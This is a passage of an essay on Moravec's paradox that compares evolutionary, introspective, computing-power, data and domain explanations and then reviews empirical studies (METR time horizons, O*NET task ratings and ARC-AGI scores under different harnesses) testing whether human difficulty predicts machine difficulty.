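- Brooks was describing researchers. Looking back in 2002, he wrote that they had taken intelligence to be whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and calculus, and had left out telling a cup from a chair.
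- The psychologist Steven Pinker made the broadest claim in 1994, that the main lesson of 35 years of AI was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

Moravec compared two groups of tasks at one point in time. Programs now recognize objects in photographs very well, so part of his claim is out of date, but it wasn't wrong when he wrote it. Pinker's version applies to every problem at any time, so any task that is easy for both people and machines is an exception to it. Brooks's version concerns only what researchers chose to work on, so it could be true even if how hard a task is for people had nothing to do with how hard it is for machines.

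### Evolution

The best-known explanation is evolutionary. Simon gave it in a mid-1980s lecture, *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*, before Moravec's book came out. He said that nature had had 400 million years to perfect the senses and limbs of mammals, but only a couple of million to work on the newer parts of the brain. He concluded that professors were easier to automate than bulldozer drivers. Moravec made the same argument, but put the age of abstract thought at less than 100,000 years.

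1. Natural selection improves a useful skill slowly, so it has improved old skills far more than new ones.
2. People and their ancestors have seen and moved for hundreds of millions of years, but have reasoned abstractly only recently.
3. A programmer who wants human-level performance has to match what selection has achieved.
4. Programmers should therefore find seeing and moving harder to match than abstract reasoning.

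Under the third premise, a task's difficulty is relative to how good people are at it. On this view, arithmetic was easy to automate because people are so bad at it. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) gave the example of William Shanks, who spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated that ordinary computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception and movement.

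How long ago a skill evolved doesn't by itself predict how hard it is to program, however. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, pointed out that animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers pass information to each other much faster than people can. He therefore added a second condition, that selection for the skill must also have been strong. Seeing and moving were always under selection pressure, but communication was under little until human culture took off, because an animal that communicates well gains little if the rest of its species communicates badly.

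Erdil also proposed a way to recognize such skills today. Strong selection should leave people nearly equal at a skill, and we tend to judge a skill easy when the best people are hardly better at it than the average person. For example, nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's, while one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. Erdil therefore expects machines to take over a task sooner when the gap between average and best, after equal training, is wider. He named the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novels, music and digital art, and parts of senior management as early cases. He expected machines to take over the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later.

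Erdil's predicted order looks right so far, since AI systems in 2026 write a great deal of software and no robot competes with a plumber. But language models could already write useful programs in December 2024, and anyone who extended recent trends would have forecast much the same. Variation in ability between people, which Erdil offers as only one signal among many, is also unreliable. Adults hardly differ in their ability to count to twenty, even though counting is a recent cultural skill that any computer has. In 1992 the biologist David Houle found that traits closely tied to survival and reproduction show more heritable variation, relative to their average, than body measurements do, which is the opposite of what Erdil's reasoning suggests.

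### Is the genome big enough?

Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode "a billion years of experience". The genome is much too small to hold the skills themselves, if he meant that evolution stored them there.

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, or 2 bits, which makes 750 megabytes in all. (Erdil gives 400, which seems too low unless the data is compressed.)
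2. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. At one byte each, their strengths would fill 100 terabytes.
3. The brain therefore holds roughly 130,000 times as much information as the genome.

Erdil concludes that the genome can specify the brain's general design, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and that each person learns the rest. Moravec had noticed the same mismatch by 1998 and compared the newborn brain to a block of marble that experience carves. If sight is mostly learned, engineers might make up for a worse design by giving a program many more examples.

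A small genome can still produce complex inborn behavior. A foal, for example, stands up within an hour or two of birth. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behavior is inborn, and that the genome contains compact rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of connections. So the size argument rules out a stored copy of every skill, but selection could still have made some skills very hard to imitate.

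The time evolution took to produce a skill is also a poor measure of how much design the skill required. Commenting on Moravec's early essay *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), McCarthy remarked that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on very simple organisms. The essay itself used evolution as a reason for optimism. Octopuses developed eyes and large brains independently of vertebrates, and one was filmed working out how to pull the cork from a bowl containing a lobster. Moravec thought that if intelligence had arisen more than once, it might be easier to build than people supposed. A skill can therefore look hard because it took so long to evolve, or easy because it evolved several times.

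A more serious objection is that reasoning may not be a separate, newer skill. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, suspects that nobody can build abstract reasoning without the older abilities underneath it. Moravec partly agreed, writing that reasoning works only because unconscious sensory and motor knowledge supports it. If so, a program that reasons about everyday life needs that knowledge too, and reasoning should have been hard to program from the start. The early programs seemed to show otherwise only because their problems came from closed domains.

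Language models complicate this objection because they reason fairly well about objects they have never seen or touched. The older knowledge may be necessary, but a machine can evidently learn much of it from text written by people who have seen and touched those objects.

### What people cannot report

A second explanation is that, before machine learning worked well, programmers had to spell out every step of a task. People can describe the steps of long division or a proof, but not the steps of recognizing a face. Minsky thought that thousands or perhaps millions of small processes lie behind common sense, and that we don't notice them because they run automatically.

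The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the general point in 1966, when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He had earlier used cycling as an example. A cyclist who starts to fall turns the handlebars towards the fall, along a curve whose sharpness depends on the angle of lean and the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this, and learning the formula doesn't teach anyone to ride.

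Moravec also accepted this explanation. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked Moravec how he knew that AI lacked computing power rather than knowledge. Moravec replied that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a giant mistake in hoping to reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought", when most of what people know is unconscious.

If introspection was the obstacle, it should have mattered much less once programs could learn from examples. Image and speech recognition fit this prediction well, since both improved greatly after learning replaced handwritten rules.

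Chess doesn't fit the explanation that skills are hard to program when people can't describe how they do them, because strong players can't report most of what they know either. In his lecture, Simon described experiments in which a grandmaster looked at a position from a real game for ten seconds and then put 23 or more of its 25 pieces back correctly. A good amateur managed 6 or 7. When the pieces were placed at random, the grandmaster did no better than the amateur. Simon concluded that a grandmaster has learned at least 50,000 patterns, each linked to an idea about what to do. Nobody could write these out for a programmer, but computers won at chess by searching millions of positions. People's inability to describe a skill is therefore an obstacle to programming it only if there is no other way to do the task. Engineers have even built robots that ride bicycles, using physics rather than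 cyclists' descriptions of how they ride.

Researchers now train robots to fold laundry from demonstrations instead of trying to write down how people handle cloth, yet the robots still fail often. The limits of introspection explain a good deal about AI before 2012, but they can't explain which tasks are hard for programs that are trained instead of written by hand.

### Computing power and the retina

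Moravec's experience with the Stanford Cart led him to a simpler explanation, that the computers were too slow. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he wrote that a vision program could follow a white line at 1 million instructions per second (MIPS), patches of gray at 10 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS. He thought rough three-dimensional awareness took about 1,000 MIPS, and finding solid objects in clutter about 10,000 MIPS.

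He also argued that AI had barely begun. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but most AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, because laboratories had little money and bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Then the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs followed that could read print, recognize speech and steer vehicles.

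Hanson, an economist, objected that Moravec had picked the fields that were short of computing power. Many AI researchers avoided those fields for that reason and worked on problems they thought were held back by a lack of knowledge. Language models have since blurred this distinction. Language was a leading example of a problem that needed knowledge, and the models got that knowledge by using enormous computing power to learn from text.

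To estimate how much computing power it would take to match a whole brain, Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs did similar work.

1. A million nerve fibers leave the retina. Each reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, so one image needs a million detections.
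2. The eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

This comes to only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate was for very efficient programs that reproduce the overall function of groups of about a thousand neurons.

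Moravec had made such estimates before, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how they changed.

| When | Operations per second | Method | When the hardware would be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Comparing switching in brains and in circuits | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo program |
| 1988 | 10^13 | The retina, scaled up by number of neurons | By 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
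| 1998 | 10^14 | The retina, scaled up by volume | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

The last forecast was good. A graphics card that went on sale for $2,000 in 2025 can do about 10^14 arithmetic operations a second. It is much less certain that 10^14 is the right target.

Step 4 is the weakest. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. A sheet of that size would be about 1/30,000 of the brain, so he must have had an even smaller one in mind. Anatomists put the area of the human retina at about 11 square centimeters, which would reduce the factor of 100,000 to about 3,000 and the whole estimate to about 3 million MIPS. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, doubted that the retina was typical of the brain, because it is flat and highly specialized. He preferred to count neurons, which gives a factor of 1,000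 to 10,000. He thought this showed that Moravec's figure was too low, but a smaller factor lowers the estimate, so Moravec's figure would be too high. Sandberg's separate estimate, based on signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, was 100 times higher than Moravec's.

The first step also leaves out some of what the retina does. Carlsmith (2020), who consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, noted that the retina anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and signals when something expected is missing. Starting from Moravec's figure for the retina, he got 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second for the brain, depending on how one scales up. Starting from neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately, he got 10^16 to 10^20. Estimates from one method can therefore differ by a factor of 100 million. Relying mostly on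 other methods, Carlsmith judged that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain.

Moravec thought chess confirmed his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of that estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brain's power to chess. But Moravec had no independent way to measure that fraction, and he could have said 1/3 if Deep Blue had needed to be ten times as fast.

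### McCarthy's objection

The oldest and best objection to the computing explanation comes from McCarthy (1976), *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a reply to the essay in which Moravec first compared vision with computers. Moravec had estimated that the human visual system applies 1,000 simple operations to each million-point image, and that the laboratory's PDP-10 computer took 160 seconds to perform each one. McCarthy calculated that the computer would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one picture. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If only speed was missing, he should have been able to show a program that saw properly but slowly, and no such program existed.

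McCarthy thought existing computers might well be powerful enough for human-level intelligence if the programs were good enough, and that a billion times more power might not be enough with the ideas of the day. Something close to the slow program he had in mind would have been possible. Carlsmith cites a modern network that classifies a picture in about a billion operations, which a 1-MIPS machine could do in about 17 minutes, ignoring its small memory.

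But nobody could have written that network by hand, and training one takes far more computation than running it. If its two graphics cards ran at peak speed, training AlexNet took about 1.5 × 10^18 operations, which would have taken a 1-MIPS machine nearly 50,000 years. McCarthy was right that computing power was no use without a method, but Moravec was also right that the computers were far too slow, because the method that eventually worked needed much faster ones.

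The difference between running a network and training one also explains why Moravec's estimates came true late. At ten pictures a second, the network in Carlsmith's example needs about 10,000 MIPS, which is Moravec's figure for finding objects in clutter. If the computing power available to AI researchers had kept doubling every year, they would have had that much by about 2002. Good object recognition came ten years later, when researchers also had enough photographs and enough computing power to train networks on them.

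### Data and feedback

A learning program improves by comparing what it did with a right answer or a score. Researchers can easily get far more of these comparisons for some tasks than for others. Machines should learn a task early if it has plenty of examples or if a computer can check the answers, regardless of how hard people find it.

Chess has a clear result, and a program can play itself millions of times. Translation programs can learn from text that governments and websites publish in two languages. A program such as Lean can check a formal proof. But there is no large public record of how hard to pull when folding a shirt, and each practice attempt takes time and requires a robot. The 2026 BEHAVIOR contest included 1,950 hours of demonstrations, fewer than a toddler spends awake in six months.

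Narayanan applies the same reasoning to professional work. A program can't write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which were good, as it can with chess moves. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed the "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the result. He wanted checks to be objective, fast, accurate and easy to repeat many times, and to show how good an answer is as well as whether it is right.

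Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, connected this to computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that 70 years of AI research showed that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech and vision, he wrote, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of the task into programs, which helped at first but later held the programs back. The breakthroughs came from search and learning, which keep improving as computers get faster. Moravec had made a similar argument in 1976, writing that "with enough power anything will fly" and comparing AI with aircraft, which need a strong enough engine before a good wing is much help.

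Brooks replied to Sutton within days that people still supply a great deal of the knowledge. For example, people had to design convolutional networks and collect and label the photographs. His examples are correct, but they show people choosing a structure that suits a whole class of problems, which supplies far less knowledge than telling a program what a cup looks like.

The objection that people learn from so little is harder to answer. A 13-year-old has heard or read something like 100 million words, while developers train leading language models on trillions. Erdil estimates that a brain uses 10^23 to 10^25 operations by the age of 30, and that leading AI systems already use more, as well as much more data. If so, the brain must have better ways of learning at least some skills. In that case, data is insufficient partly because current methods need so much of it, and a better method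 could make the existing data enough.

Plentiful data and quick scoring aren't always sufficient, either. Stock prices provide both, but traders who find a pattern use it until it disappears.

### Closed and open domains

According to the last explanation, how hard a task is to program depends on whether someone can give the program everything relevant, which is possible in a closed domain but not in an open one. A method that works in a closed domain may therefore be useless in an open one, even if the tasks in both involve "reasoning".

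Brooks thought that researchers had hidden this difficulty from themselves. In a passage quoted in the historical review *Intelligence without Representation*, he wrote that by choosing only the relevant facts, they reduced a complex world to "a simple closed system". For example, a programmer might tell the computer that a person can sit or stand on a chair. The programmer has then already done most of the work of understanding the scene by deciding that the chair matters and what it is for.

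This explanation separates tasks differently from the evolutionary one. Simon observed that welding in a factory was ordinary automation, while welding pipes on an uneven sea floor might require AI. Both are physical skills, but engineers have arranged the factory so that nothing unexpected happens. A program can also work in an open domain without a body. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, replying to Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots*, proposed studying programs at work in real operating systems and databases, which are cheaper than robots and were not built to make an experiment easy.

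The domain explanation accounts for the early successes better than any other. But it also suggests that machines should have mastered nearly every closed task before any open one, and they did not. Each digit of a zip code has only ten possible values, yet nobody could write good rules for reading them. Go is as closed as chess, but machines did not beat the best players until 2016. Language models, however, became useful for translation and conversation, which are among the most open tasks.

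Narayanan still considers reasoning in open domains such as law and science unsolved. That is fair if the standard is replacing an expert, but it has become harder to defend as a claim that methods from closed domains don't carry over. Developers now train language models partly on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and some of the improvement carries over to other questions, though how much is still disputed.

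### The explanations compared

In the table, "early" and "late" are relative to the whole range of tasks that researchers have tried, not only these five.

| | Chess | Recognizing objects | Translation | Folding laundry | Original research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | Computer beat the champion in 1997 | Very good on photographs by 2015 | Good enough for most everyday uses by about 2020 | Some garments by 2026 | Some results by 2026, mainly where computers can check answers |
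| Evolution | Early | Late | Between chess and vision | Late | Early |
| Introspection | Late, since strong players can't report most of what they know | Late, then quick once programs learn | Late, then quick once programs learn | Late, then quick once programs learn | Late, since people can't report where ideas come from |
| Computing power | When machines reach about 3 million MIPS | At about 10,000 MIPS, so around 2002 | No separate estimate | By about 2030 | By about 2030 |
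| Data and feedback | Early | When there are enough labeled pictures | When there is enough text | Late | Early in mathematics and software, late elsewhere |
| Closed or open domain | Early | Late | Late | Early in a laundry plant, late at home | Late |

Each explanation gets at least one case wrong. If the evolutionary account were right, translation would have come before vision, because language is much newer than sight, and research would have been among the early successes, which it was not. The introspection account fails on chess and laundry, for the reasons already given. Predictions based on computing power were right about the date for chess but ten years early for vision, and affordable machines with the power Moravec called for still can't run a household. The domain account does not easily explain translation. The account based on data and feedback fits best, although Deep Blue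 needed few examples and relied mostly on search.

Sutton's argument fits the history of chess, Go, speech and vision, but he wrote in 2019, when he already knew how those cases had turned out, so they can't test it. Moravec took more of a risk in 1998, when he pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were on the peaks that would flood last. He was right that hand-eye coordination would come late, but programs could hold a friendly conversation, at least in writing, well before robots could clear a kitchen table.

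Folding laundry may soon provide a fairer test, because the explanations lead to different predictions and the result isn't yet known. Companies are collecting far larger sets of recordings of people and robots handling objects. If robots trained on these recordings learn to fold almost anything in an unfamiliar home, without a major advance in learning methods, the lack of data was probably the main obstacle. If they remain clumsy after seeing many times more examples than a child does, the evolutionary explanation will look much stronger.

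## Whether human difficulty predicts machine difficulty

Moravec, Simon and Erdil all tried to explain why skills that people find effortless were hard to program. Their explanations are needed only if the pattern holds for tasks in general, not just for the few that people usually mention. Nobody had tested whether it does when Moravec published his book in 1988, and one of the field's founders had already rejected the idea.

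### Newell's "myth"

In his 1983 essay, Newell wrote that "a myth grew up" in the field that higher reasoning was fairly easy to automate, while the abilities people share with other animals, such as recognition, were very difficult. He traced the myth to the split of 1955–1965, more than twenty years before Moravec's book. The problem-solving camp considered recognition trivial, but according to the myth, recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem solving was an add-on.

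Newell gave no evidence that the belief was false. He also had a stake in rejecting it, since he had spent his career on problem solving and the belief made that look like the easy part. In 1983 the evidence seemed to be against him, because the Stanford Cart had recently needed five hours to cross a room.

His dates, though approximate by his own account, are more useful than his verdict. Roberts finished his program for recognizing blocks in 1963, and the Summer Vision Project began in 1966. If the belief was common by 1965, it can't have originated in decades of failed work on vision.

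### The tasks that nobody mentions

Narayanan wrote in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for machines, and plot the results. Choosing the sample is difficult because AI researchers mostly discuss two of the four possible combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines.

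| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright a picture is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers have good reasons to concentrate on tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, or the reverse. Soccer is a useful test of progress because people show that the skill is possible, and automated web search is valuable because people search so slowly. But few people remark on the thousands of simple tasks that programmers automate, and few serious researchers spend years on problems that neither people nor machines can solve.

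Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, with 250 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, so human difficulty doesn't predict machine difficulty. Suppose also that people notice 90 percent of the tasks where the two differ and 10 percent of the tasks where they match.

| | All tasks | Tasks people notice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 250 | 25 |
| Hard for both | 250 | 25 |
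| Easy for people, hard for machines | 250 | 225 |
| Hard for people, easy for machines | 250 | 225 |
| **Correlation** | **0** | **−0.8** |

In a symmetrical table like this one, the correlation is the number of matched tasks minus the number of mismatched tasks, divided by the total. For the tasks people notice, that is (50 − 450) / 500, or −0.8. Selection can even reverse a real relationship. If 700 of the 1,000 tasks were matched, again split equally, the true correlation would be +0.4. With the same rates of attention, people would notice 70 matched tasks and 270 mismatched ones, giving a correlation of about −0.6.

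So selection alone could produce a pattern like Moravec's. The example doesn't prove that it did, because nobody has measured how much attention each type of task gets. The example also works only if someone can list and count all tasks, but seeing could count as one task or a million. Any real test has to start from a particular list, and its result may depend on the list.

Narayanan concludes that the paradox can't predict which problems will be easy for AI. Others still use it for that purpose. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) rates American jobs by how exposed they are to AI, partly on the assumption that machines will have more trouble with tasks that people perform about equally well. This assumption is close to Erdil's argument from evolution.

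### METR's study of task length

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made the best-known measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks from three sets to compare how long a task takes a skilled person with how often AI models complete it.

- 66 single steps took people between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the person had to pick out which of four files was a shell script.
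- 97 tasks, mostly in software, took from 1 minute to 30 hours. Converting a data file from one format to another took 56 minutes.
- 7 research problems in machine learning took 8 hours each.

People with relevant experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. They ran 16 models, released between 2019 and 2025, about eight times on each task.

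The longer a task took people, the less often the models completed it. The logarithm of human time accounted for 83 percent of the variation in the models' average success, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.9. If tasks that are hard for people were generally easy for machines, success should have risen with human time.

METR summarizes each model by its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for o3 (2025).

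Longer tasks are probably harder for models because they have more steps at which something can go wrong, as with household robots. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined this idea in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a model has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed half of the tasks that take people 59 minutes, so it should complete 80 percent of tasks that take 59 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, which is fairly close for such a simple rule.

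The correlation is high largely because the tasks vary so much in length. The longest took more than 100,000 times as long as the shortest, and almost any measure of difficulty would separate a three-second question from a day's programming. Similarly, age predicts height very well in a group that ranges from newborns to adults, but hardly at all among people in their thirties.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but less well in the middle of the range, where tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. An increase in a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one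 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

Nguyen and Fithian also looked at repeated attempts by the same system at the same task. If success depended only on how long a task takes humans, about 60 percent of these sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83 percent, so a task's difficulty for a particular system also depends on something other than how long it takes humans.

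The time people take is also an imperfect measure of how difficult they find a task. Kwa and colleagues averaged only the successful attempts, and people failed nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks. A task that most people failed but a few solved quickly would therefore count as short. The time also depends on who does the task. When METR had outside contractors fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's times.

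### The same minute in different domains

All of METR's tasks came from software and nearby fields, whereas Moravec had compared very different abilities, such as playing checkers and seeing. Thomas Kwa and his colleagues made a rough comparison of this broader kind in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), using published scores on nine existing tests.

The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in software, science questions and mathematics contests, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser. Epoch AI gave an example from OSWorld, a test of simple computer chores. People completed about 73 percent of the chores, typically in less than two minutes, while the best systems of the time completed a little over 40 percent. OSWorld's designers attributed 75 percent of the failures they examined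 to inaccurate mouse clicks. Conversely, Epoch AI pointed out that models could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

Human difficulty can predict machine difficulty within each domain and still fail to predict it across domains. Suppose a model can solve mathematics problems that take people up to an hour, but only computer chores that take them up to a minute. In both domains, tasks that take people longer are harder for the model, yet it will solve a 30-minute mathematics problem and fail a two-minute chore. METR's correlation and Moravec's remark are compatible because METR compared programming tasks with each other, while Moravec compared reasoning with perception and movement.

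The gaps between domains also change. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. The figure is the company's own, and it can't be compared directly with the old score because OSWorld 2.0 is a new version of the test. Even so, computer chores are a much less convincing example of something machines can't do than they were in 2025.

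Some measures of a task's length or value were poor guides to its difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7 percent of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The drop is small for such a large difference in length, perhaps because a question about a long video may concern only a few moments of it. The prices clients had offered for a set of freelance programming jobs didn't predict which ones OpenAI's o1 could do, which surprised METR.

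*BRIDGE* (2026) uses models' performance on a task to estimate how long people would need to complete it. This could replace much of the expensive work of timing people, but only in domains where harder tasks take longer.

### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people do in each occupation, is the nearest thing to a general list of tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on realistic examples written for 6,648 of its tasks, and collected more than 60,000 ratings of the responses from people who had done the work. A response counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

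The models succeeded 60 percent of the time, and making a task ten times as long lowered their success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. Length had no statistically significant effect in roughly half of the job families.

METR's results imply a much steeper drop. On its software tasks, each doubling of length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. At that rate, a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time would succeed about 17 percent of the time on tasks ten times as long.

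Part of the difference may come from the methods. Workers reported from experience how long a task takes, and errors in those reports would make the relationship look weaker than it is. Software checked most of METR's answers, while a rater may miss a mistake in a long document. But the tasks also differ. One wrong line of code can stop a program from working, whereas a memo with one weak paragraph may still be usable.

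This list is also a selective sample. Before the study began, the researchers used GPT-4 to screen the O*NET tasks and kept those for which it estimated that a language model would cut the time needed by at least 10 percent. This excluded purely physical work, where Moravec's claim is strongest.

### Comparing individual questions

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare people and models question by question, and they mostly find a positive or weak relationship between human and machine difficulty. *The Shared Word* (2026) uses a set of Dutch word puzzles, each with three human judgments. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that three of the models solved, grouped by how many of the human judgments were right.

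| Model | None right | One right | Two right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 17.8 | 25.5 | 36.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 | 13.1 | 14.8 | 24.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 8.2 |

The models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved, although the weakest model showed no clear trend. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers examined these puzzles and couldn't find a single cause. Three judgments are too few to establish that a puzzle is hard for people in general.

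A similar pattern appears in grammar. Readers stumble over "The old man the boat" because they first take "man" for a noun. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that sentence structures hard for people are also hard for language models, though the strongest models did better than people on some of them.

Human difficulty predicts machine difficulty less reliably for questions of fact. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models correctly answered 60 percent of French trivia questions labeled for beginners, 52 percent at the middle level and 48 percent of those for experts. But on their weakest topics, the models did little better than guessing at every level, while five French speakers did steadily worse as the questions got harder. Beginner questions are easy for people who share a culture, but a model's training data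 may contain very little about the subject. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), 67 percent of people gave the right answer, "lantern", to a Japanese quiz question that GPT-4o often answered with "torch".

Human and machine difficulty are least related in studies where people judged how hard questions were instead of attempting them. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated how hard questions were for models from the models' answers. These estimates were only weakly related to most human measures of difficulty, such as experts' ratings of easy, medium or hard. This may be due as much to the ratings as to the models, because experts can misjudge what students find hard.

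Models are also poor at estimating which questions people find difficult. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that different models' estimates tended to match each other but not students' actual results, and that larger models were not reliably better. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many studies of automatic grading, found that the answers human graders disagreed on were not reliably the ones that models graded badly.

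None of these studies found that questions get easier for models as they get harder for people. But all of them used written questions, which language models handle best, so they can't test the contrast between reasoning and physical skill.

### Tests meant to be easy for people

The designers of the ARC-AGI tests look for tasks that are, in the words of *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), "easy for humans, hard for AI," so the tests are not a neutral sample. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. The second version, from 2025, requires more steps of reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for a typical task in the first version and 300 seconds in the second. The third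 version consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

| Test | When | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | May 2025 | o3, at medium effort | 53.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | March 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | above 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3, at medium effort | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard setup | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
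| ARC-AGI-3, Standard setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

Low scores on these tests are poor evidence for Moravec's paradox, because the designers deliberately chose tasks from the part of Narayanan's table that is easy for people and hard for AI. Kwa and colleagues noted that many other AI tests have the same bias, since their makers drop questions that current models can already answer.

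"Easy for people" is also a looser description than it sounds. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the designers of the second version removed tasks that fewer than two people had solved. This shows that the remaining tasks are possible, but not that most people would find them easy. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, reports that roughly 75 percent of individuals solve a given task.

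Astra's two scores come from the same model playing the same games under different harnesses. A harness is the program that shows a model each position in the game and controls what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its previous work.

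OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two figures came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 percent and Astra's 62.7 percent.

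How hard these games appear to be for machines depends on the test setup, and switching between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter changes the result by 37 percentage points. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. For comparing machines with people, the Provider Adapter seems at least as fair, since human players can also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A study that gives machine difficulty as a single number may therefore mislead.

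ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI at the ARC-AGI-3 games even after models could finish them. About 500 members of the public played the games, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares their moves with Astra's. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The median includes only people who finished the level, so the comparison doesn't favor the model. The third ARC test stayed hard for roughly six months, compared with about five years for the first.

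### How solved tasks drop off the list

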